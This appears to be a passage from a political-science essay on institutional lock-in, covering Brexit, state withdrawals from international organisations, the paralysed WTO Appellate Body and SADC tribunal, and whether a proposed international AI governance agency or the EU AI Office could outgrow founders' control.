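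Other economists think the loss was smaller. China Daily (2025) reports that Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, puts it at 4 per cent. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, accepts that Brexit probably did some harm but considers the higher estimate almost entirely wrong. The choice of comparison countries matters. One of the five weightings in Bloom and colleagues gives the United States 61 per cent of the total, so unusually fast American growth would increase the estimated loss on that measure. Even the lower estimate is a large loss for a country.

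These figures don't measure exactly what Pierson had in mind, which was the losses that could keep a state in an institution it would not join today. Those losses are the upheaval of leaving, such as years of uncertainty and the time managers spent preparing, and investments that lost their value when the rules changed. The figures also include losses from new trade barriers, which a country that had never joined would face as well.

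### Did the cost prevent exit?

Pierson was right that leaving would be costly, but he also thought the cost would stop a member from leaving, and it did not stop Britain. Voters could not have known the exact figure, but they had plenty of warning. Forecasts from around the time of the referendum predicted an average long-run loss of about 4 per cent of output. Bloom and colleagues found that these forecasts were fairly accurate for the first five years but underestimated the loss over the first ten.

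The timing of the costs helps to explain why they did not prevent exit. Pierson assumed that a change would hurt politicians early and benefit them late, if at all. With Brexit, much of the political benefit came early and the economic losses built up gradually, so a short time horizon favoured leaving. Cameron, who wanted to stay, promised a referendum when his party was losing voters to the UK Independence Party, and Johnson won a large majority by promising to complete Brexit. The estimated losses grew from 4 to 6 per cent of output in 2021 to 6 to 8 per cent in 2025.

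Britain also had less to undo than most members, because it had kept its own currency and border controls. A country in the euro would have to introduce a new currency during the crisis its departure would cause. No other member state has left since, and Britain's difficulties may have discouraged some of them. The difficulty of leaving may therefore still deter governments in general, even though it did not stop Britain.

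### The Court of Justice in Northern Ireland

Leaving did not entirely free Britain from the Court of Justice. Northern Ireland has a land border with the Republic of Ireland, which is still in the Union, and neither side wanted to put customs posts on it after decades of violence. Johnson's agreement avoided this by keeping Northern Ireland under European rules on goods and moving the checks to the sea crossing from Great Britain.

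The Court makes the final decision on what those rules mean. The Commission can take Britain to the Court for breaking them, and British courts can refer questions about them through the preliminary ruling procedure that made the Court powerful in the 1960s. They can also refer questions about the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before the transition ended, but generally only in cases that begin by the end of 2028.

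In 2022 Johnson's government introduced a bill that would have ended the Court's role in Northern Ireland without the Union's agreement. Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister that October, dropped the bill the next year in return for the Windsor Framework. The framework reduced the checks and gave members of the Northern Ireland Assembly a way to object to new European rules on goods, but the Court kept its role. Although the government had a majority in Parliament, it decided that removing a foreign court's authority over part of its territory was not worth a trade conflict with the Union and trouble at the Irish border.

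The agreement does contain a way out. The Assembly must periodically decide whether to keep the rules on goods. If it refuses, they lapse two years later, along with most of the Court's role. In December 2024 it voted by 48 to 36 to keep them for another four years.

### How often states withdraw

Withdrawals like Britain's are rare. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals worldwide between 1914 and 2022, which is three to four a year, or about two per country over the whole period. They include only organisations that are based on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They find no recent increase, even though there are now many more organisations to leave.

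Most states may be content to stay, so a low rate of withdrawal does not show that they are trapped. An unfulfilled threat to leave may not show that a government is trapped either. By one count in the same work, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, but some stay because the threat worked. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay one another to deliver foreign mail. It cancelled its departure after securing lower costs for itself. States do sometimes leave regional organisations, where Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave and over 50 exits since 1945.

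States are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they have reason to bargain before their position gets worse. About half of all states that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, under President Reagan and again in 2018, and came back both times. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

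Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. This counts somewhat against Pierson's argument that members stay because leaving becomes harder over time. States have usually adapted more to organisations with more authority, so one might expect them to leave those organisations less often. But powerful organisations also give their members more reason to leave, and the two effects could cancel out. Legal authority is also an imperfect guide to how far firms and ministries have adapted. A court that few people use may have a great deal of authority and still be easy to leave.

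### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025, and the country left a year later. On 7 January 2026, he ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) divides them into 31 United Nations entities and 35 others. They include the United Nations climate convention and its scientific panel, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

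The 66 withdrawals ordered by the United States can't be compared directly with the historical rate, at which all countries together would take more than 18 years to make that many. That rate covers only formal intergovernmental organisations, and most of the bodies on the list are not. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the other bodies are forums, funds or programmes. Some have no member states, including the United Nations University, which published their analysis. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that withdrawing from the United Nations bodies means that the United States stops taking part or stops paying.

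The administration stayed in the United Nations itself, where the United States has a Security Council veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. It mostly left bodies in which it had less influence and which were easy to leave. This pattern fits Pierson's view that governments tend to stay in institutions that are hard to leave, but it fits Moravcsik's equally well, because the United States also benefits most from the organisations it stayed in.

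A state that leaves recovers its own freedom without necessarily weakening the institution. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that withdrawals generally lead to an organization's death, although the departure of founding members does raise the risk. Withdrawal may even leave an institution's freedom of action intact. In the earlier example, five governments prefer levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and unanimity lets judges who want 10 move the policy as far as 8. If the government at 2 leaves in protest, the judges can still move it to 8. They lose some freedom only if the government at 8 leaves, and that government has the least reason to do so.

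### How the United States disabled the WTO's appeal court

The United States has stopped an international court from functioning without leaving it. In World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes, a panel rules first, and either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Its members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal.

WTO members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so a losing government cannot block the decision. But they appoint the court's judges by consensus, which lets any one government keep a seat empty.

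American governments complained for years that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations that member states had never accepted. The United States has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). This is a complaint about a gap in control. The United States could not close the gap by changing the agreements, because other members would have had to consent, so it used appointments instead. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new selection. As terms ended and one judge resigned, the body shrank from seven judges to three. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, too few for a quorum.

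Since the next day, the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, according to the European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty court, and the ruling is not binding while the appeal is pending. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States itself appealed a panel ruling on its tax credits in February 2026, the same month in which it blocked new appointments for the 95th time.

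Other governments have built a partial replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Its members send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators. Some governments also negotiate after a panel has ruled. In November 2026 China and Türkiye again asked the WTO to delay adopting a ruling on electric cars so they could keep looking for a settlement.

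On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. This was the 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. The US trade office had said in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026) that the country's basic concerns remained unaddressed. The consensus rule is one subject of the current talks on reforming the WTO, which aim for some kind of result at a ministerial conference in 2028, but there is little sign of one yet. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes an expert who called the latest reports on the talks "soul destroying reading".

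The United States recovered much of its freedom from the court, but at least 132 other members lost a court they wanted to keep. Requiring everyone's consent protects the Court of Justice, but it can destroy an institution that needs the same consent to keep working.

A government that blocked appointments to the Court of Justice would keep the existing judges in place. The judges serve six-year terms, and all the governments must agree on each appointment, but a judge whose term has ended stays in office until a successor arrives. By contrast, members of the Appellate Body whose terms had ended could at most finish the appeals they had already begun, and the United States objected even to that.

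### The Southern African tribunal

Southern African governments also disabled a court by leaving its seats empty, but they acted together. The Southern African Development Community opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Two years later a Zimbabwean farmer, Mike Campbell, asked it to stop his government from taking his land. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe's land seizures discriminated against white farmers and denied them a hearing in court.

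Zimbabwe refused to obey, and the tribunal referred the matter to the summit of the region's heads of state. The summit, which decides by consensus, took no action against Zimbabwe. In August 2010 it instead ordered a review of the tribunal and did not reappoint the judges whose terms were ending. The next year it confirmed that the tribunal should hear no cases. In 2014 the leaders signed a protocol for a new tribunal that could hear only disputes between states, which would shut out people like Campbell.

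The leaders had stopped the tribunal less than two years after the ruling, without first amending the treaty that established it. Under both Pierson's account and the rules-based one, governments should succeed when they all agree. Pierson could add that the tribunal was only five years old, so few firms or officials had arranged their affairs around it. The case doesn't show whether an older tribunal would have survived, because the leaders' agreement might have been enough to close that one too.

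In 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the country's president had acted unlawfully by taking part in the tribunal's suspension and signing the new protocol. South Africa then withdrew its signature, but this did not bring the tribunal back. In Europe, national courts had made the Court of Justice hard to ignore by applying its rulings every day, but the South African judgment came eight years after the leaders had stopped the tribunal, when national courts had no rulings left to apply.

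### How often international organisations die

Governments abolish whole organisations more often than theories of lock-in might suggest. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) tracks 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and finds that 218 of them (39 per cent) had died by 2015. Half of these died within twenty years of being founded. The count covers organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office and regular meetings, but excludes bodies that other organisations created.

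Many of the deaths returned no power to governments. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other bodies. Governments dissolved 58 outright and let 48 fade away, defined as ten years without activity. Without the replacements and mergers, the death rate falls to about 21 per cent.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, exclude replacements and mergers from the start. Using a slightly different list, they found that 140 of 534 organisations (26 per cent) had died. The rate was 33 per cent for minor organisations but 10 per cent for major ones, defined as those with at least half the world's states as members, strong institutions such as a court, or at least 50 staff. Only one of the 49 organisations with 300 or more staff had died. After checking individual records, they raised the number of dead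 major organisations from 16 to 21. One addition was the International Refugee Organization, which had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 but closed a few years later because governments saw no further need for it.

These figures fit the idea that institutions become harder to remove as they grow, but they do not establish why. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations, 36 of which had died by 2014, and concluded that a large secretariat was the main protection against death. Staff may fight to save their jobs, or find new work for the organisation. Governments may also give the most staff to the organisations they value most, which would probably survive anyway. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had died. The researchers classed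 an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a large staff, which could make small organisations look more fragile than they were.

The same analysis found that clauses letting members withdraw or amend the treaty had no significant effect on survival, and neither did clauses setting a date for the treaty to end. Organisations rarely end by expiry in any case. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found only four deaths by expiry among the 218.

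### What happened when the Coal and Steel Community expired

The European Coal and Steel Community was one of those four. Its six founders signed a treaty in 1951 that would last fifty years from the day it came into force, and the Community ended on 23 July 2002. Ending it required no vote, so no single government could have prolonged it with a veto.

Little of the European Coal and Steel Community's authority went back to national governments when its treaty expired. It had shared its court with the Economic Community since 1958, and governments had merged its executive, the High Authority, into the Commission in 1967. The Economic Community's treaty had left coal and steel to the older treaty, so when that treaty expired, the general European rules on trade, competition and state subsidies automatically applied to both industries. The same Commission and Court enforced them. Governments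 also transferred the Coal and Steel Community's remaining money to a European fund for research on coal and steel.

The High Authority could tax coal and steel production directly and impose production quotas in a crisis. The general treaty contained no equivalent powers, so these did end when the coal and steel treaty expired. The rest passed to the Commission and the Court under the general treaty. An expiry date therefore returns a power to governments only if no other institution can take it over.

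### Sorting the cases by default outcome

Scharpf's joint-decision trap depends on a default that keeps existing policy in force when governments disagree. In several of the cases here, the default worked against the institution, so disagreement helped those who wanted to get rid of it.

| Default outcome | Case | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | The Court of Justice's authority over the treaties | Its rulings stand, and judges stay until successors arrive |
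| Lapses | The Coal and Steel Community | The treaty ends after fifty years |
| Lapses | A state's membership of the European Union, once it has given notice | Membership ends after two years |
| Lapses | European rules on goods in Northern Ireland, and most of the Court's role there | They end two years after the Assembly refuses consent |
| Stops working without fresh consent | The WTO Appellate Body | Seats stay empty and nobody hears appeals |
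| Stops working without fresh consent | The Southern African tribunal | Judges' terms end and nobody replaces them |

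## Would an AI institution with a narrow charter gain powers its founders could not reclaim?

Governments have not yet founded an international body with authority over advanced AI, so they can still decide what would happen to its powers if they later disagreed. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These tasks look technical and limited, as the Court of Justice's did in 1957.

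### Three possible answers

Intergovernmentalists would expect a narrow charter to hold, because governments guard their power. Among writers on AI governance, Finke comes closest to this view in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke thinks governments are unlikely to create a global AI development project, partly because it could become powerful compared with any single member. A government left with too little freedom under an agreement would also be more likely to break it.

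Neofunctionalism suggests the opposite, that an institution that matters will outgrow any charter. The prediction that a modest AI agency would expand is an inference from the European evidence, mostly from the Court of Justice. Neither Finke nor the other two proposals described below make this argument. Some of their concerns point in that direction, but they are about bodies that would be powerful from the start.

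A historical institutionalist would say that this depends on conditions founders can partly control. These include the reversal rule, the default outcome, how much firms and ministries come to rely on the institution, and whether governments can follow what its staff are doing. Finke's work partly resembles this answer because it compares ways of leaving an agreement and recommends different terms for different circumstances. But Finke asks how governments should relax limits on AI once the danger has fallen, and doesn't consider an agency that has expanded against their wishes. Applying either Finke's work or Pierson's account to such an agency is therefore an inference.

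### What recent proposals would let founders take back

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Its inspection agency would police training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and measure their size by the number of arithmetic operations.

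The research organisation Forethought proposes a joint laboratory in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The laboratory would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought models the plan on Intelsat, the international project that developed the first global satellite communications network. It presents the plan as tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

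Finke recommends something closer to a standards body. Governments would cap the computing power used in training, and a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap.

| | Inspection agency (Scher and colleagues) | Joint laboratory (Forethought) | Standards body (Finke) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and track AI chips | Build AGI, and approve members' own training runs above 10²⁷ operations | Propose conditions for relaxing a cap on training |
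| Voting | The United States and China decide by consensus, and each can veto the agency's decisions | Votes follow investment, with 52% for the United States; major decisions need two-thirds | Governments must agree to the conditions |
| Funding | Contributions from the governments on the council | Members' investments, in return for a share of profits | Left open |
| Expiry | None until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Interim; definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
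| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice | No clause | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

The United States and China would keep tight control of the inspection agency. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore undo an expansion alone, whereas undoing the Court of Justice's reading of a treaty takes every member's consent. The two would also have to agree on each new director and the budget, so either could probably disable the agency by refusing, much as the United States disabled the WTO's appeal court.

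Other members of the inspection agreement would have far less control. They would accept limits on their own AI industries but have no vote, unless the two governments admitted them to the council. Leaving would be hard from the first day, because the treaty would deny large quantities of AI chips to countries outside it. The consensus rule could also bind the United States and China, because a threshold would stay in place if only one of them wanted to relax it.

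In Forethought's proposed laboratory, control depends on how members count the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the eight other founders together 15 per cent, and countries that cooperate without joining 10 per cent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other 77 per cent counted towards the majority, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes (52/77) and could take major decisions alone. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty omits that requirement.

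The draft also lets the laboratory change the threshold above which members need its approval to train a model. Changing the threshold is not listed as a major decision, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, which the United States would have. The United States could therefore extend the laboratory's authority over other members' companies without amending the treaty. Forethought limits other countries' influence on purpose, arguing that giving them a say in only a few decisions makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

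A member that disliked the result might not be free to leave. Finke explains that if a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the general law of treaties allows a state to withdraw only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Finke's agreement has the opposite default. It ends after five years if governments cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the cap or on an extension. Finke based the four months' notice for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to withdraw and respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, because governments have used such clauses controversially, as North Korea did to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation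 Treaty.

Guterres's call is much less specific than these plans. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also praised an existing UN dialogue for giving every country a voice. But a rule requiring every member's consent would be far harder to satisfy with 190 governments than with two. Forethought considers a UN-led project more legitimate than its own plan but less feasible.

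It is also unclear whether the United States would join a strong body. In September 2026 President Trump and several top executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has an AI regulator whose remit has grown. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, after the Parliament and the governments had reached a political agreement on the AI Act but before they had adopted it. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made the Office part of an existing department and drew its officials from that department's staff. The Office was to develop tests for general-purpose models (those that can serve many uses, such as the models behind chatbots), watch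 for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help the Commission prepare decisions and guidance. The decision also stated that creating the Office should not affect the powers of national authorities.

The Office is legally part of the Commission. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission must entrust this work to the Office, but any reference to the Office in the Act legally means the Commission.

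The EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

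A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus extended the Office's remit to more of the products built on AI models. Under the original Article 75, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, the Office could supervise a product such as a chatbot if one company had made both the product and the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Office "exclusively competent" for these products. It applies the same rule to products whose model was made by another company in the same corporate group, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and products that have their own European safety laws.

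A national authority that suspects a company the Office supervises of breaking the law must now ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and seal offices. They may also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The Court of Justice can cancel or change these penalties.

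The Omnibus also removed some of the Commission's powers to adopt binding rules, including one to prescribe a template for companies' monitoring plans, and left most rules on AI in machinery to a separate law. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. On balance the Office still gained, because it received exclusive authority over more products and detailed powers to investigate them.

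The Office received these powers from legislators, not by reinterpreting its mandate. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert. The Commission founded the Office on its own authority, but the power to fine companies came from the Act. There is no sign yet of a gap in control, since governments approved the wider remit only months ago.

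Its growth still partly resembles the older European cases. The Commission used its right of proposal to seek more authority for a part of itself. The legislators' stated reasons also resemble spillover. They noted that the Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models, and wanted coherent supervision of the products linked to them.

Legislators could not easily take these powers back. The Office's enforcement powers have no expiry date, so removing them would require a new law, which only the Commission could propose. Under the same regulation, it is easier to take back the Commission's power to update certain technical details, such as the amount of computing above which the law presumes a model to be especially capable. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either of them can revoke it at any time. Revoking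 it would not cancel updates already in force.

### A verification agency under three charters

A narrower body could expand without such a grant. Suppose twelve governments create an agency whose only task is to verify and certify AI training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Its charter lets staff adjust this threshold to keep pace with technology.

The threshold soon becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years, it would have fallen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, so a model that once required 10²⁵ operations would require about 4 × 10²². With a sixfold fall each year, the factor would be almost 7,800. If the threshold stays the same, the agency misses increasingly capable models, but if the staff lower it to match, they begin inspecting universities and small companies that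 the founders never meant to cover.

Verifying training alone also becomes less useful. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use too. The staff therefore ask to inspect data centres that only run finished models, arguing that their certificates would otherwise be misleading.

Meanwhile, other organizations come to rely on the certificates. Customs officials allow chip exports only to certified companies, insurers ask for certificates, and ministries stop training their own inspectors. Companies show their code to the agency but not to foreign governments, so ministers see only a short summary of each inspection. When the staff say they need wider access, nobody else has the data to contradict them, so the agency grows even though nobody wanted power for its own sake.

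After ten years, eight of the twelve governments want to confine the agency to its original task, and four prefer it as it is. The charter determines what the eight can do.

If the charter is permanent and only a unanimous vote can amend it, any one of the four can block a change. The eight can complain, disobey or leave, and those that leave lose the certificates their companies need. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join, or insist on a mandate too small to be useful. But members can rely on the agency when they give something up, because no government can easily end it.

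Suppose instead that the charter expires every five years unless all twelve governments renew it. Any of the eight could then close the agency, but might choose not to. Say that, compared with never having had an agency, each of the eight values the original agency at 4 units a year, the expanded one at −1, and closure at −3, because exporters would lose their certificates. If the only choices were renewal and closure, all eight would renew, even though they would be better off if the agency had never existed. They might still bargain for a narrower mandate, because the four supporters would also lose from closure. At the first renewal, before companies had come to rely on the certificates, the value of closure might have been only −0.5. A threat to close the agency would then have been believable, so an early renewal date protects founders better than a late one.

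The five-year charter gives governments a weaker promise than a longer one would. Suppose joining means giving up a secret military project worth 16 units, and each year of reliable checks on a rival is worth 2. Without discounting, ten guaranteed years are worth 20 units, so the government joins. With a five-year charter, only 10 units are guaranteed, so it joins only if it thinks the chance of renewal for another five years is above 60 per cent. Finke adds that AI developers who expected a limit to lapse could spend the last years preparing to expand, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would know when to lobby.

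Finally, suppose the agency is permanent but each government decides every year whether to pay its twelfth of the budget. The eight could withdraw two-thirds of the money without anyone else's consent. Cutting funds is quick but imprecise, because the staff might respond by dropping the original inspections and keeping the new ones. If some governments paid more than others, inspectors would also have reason to go easy on them. The promise is even weaker under this arrangement. If the agency never recovered from losing its funding, the government with the secret project would need to expect about eight years of inspections out of ten, so the agency would need about a 95 per cent chance of surviving each yearly decision.

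| Charter | Can the eight narrow the mandate? | Chance of survival needed before the cautious government joins |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with unanimous amendment | Only if the other four agree | None, since the agency continues by default |
| Renewable every five years | By threatening closure, if they can bear its cost | More than 60% at the one renewal |
| Annual funding | Not directly, but they can remove two-thirds of the budget | About 95% each year |

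Founders could also make the original task permanent and let only the extensions expire. The thirty-day rule in Scher and colleagues' draft works partly this way. Governments could then rely on the basic inspections, and any new power would need fresh consent. But if one government refused, the threshold would return to its old level, even if the technology had made that level useless. Governments that wanted to keep the agency effective would have to win the same vote repeatedly.

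### Where the European comparison fails

The European evidence comes from institutions with at least six founders, but an AI institution might have only two that matter. The Court of Justice could defy most governments as long as a few supported it. An agency that answered to the United States and China would have no such minority to rely on, and because each could veto its decisions, the main danger would be paralysis. A UN body with many members would be more like the European institutions.

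An international AI agency would also lack the private litigants and national judges who made the Court powerful. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could not bring a case against a government to the agency, and no domestic court would apply its decisions. If governments didn't bring it disputes, it would have few occasions to extend its authority. The AI Office is different because it works within the European legal system, where companies can challenge its decisions and the Court of Justice reviews them.

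Military stakes should make governments more attentive. Ministers overlooked the equal pay clause partly because they thought it trivial, and nobody is likely to think that about inspections of a rival's most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to verify compliance through their own intelligence services, so the agency's staff would not be the only people who understood the data. Smaller members without such services would still depend on the staff. But high stakes also make governments more willing to ignore an agency, and a country that feared falling behind might withdraw even if doing so caused it serious harm.

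Rapid technical change could make it either easier or harder for founders to reclaim powers. The Court's doctrines took decades to cause governments trouble, but an AI agency's expansion could do so within a single term, which would give even short-sighted politicians a reason to act. Companies would also have had less time to adapt to the expansion. On the other hand, founders would find it harder to foresee what their charter would mean, and a treaty that takes years to amend could be out of date before the amendment took effect.

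Unlike the European institutions, a joint laboratory would possess a powerful technology as well as legal authority. If it built AI far more capable than its members', a vote to dissolve it might not give them that capability. Forethought therefore proposes physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut the centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. Any founder could then stop the work without a vote, as long as the switches still worked.
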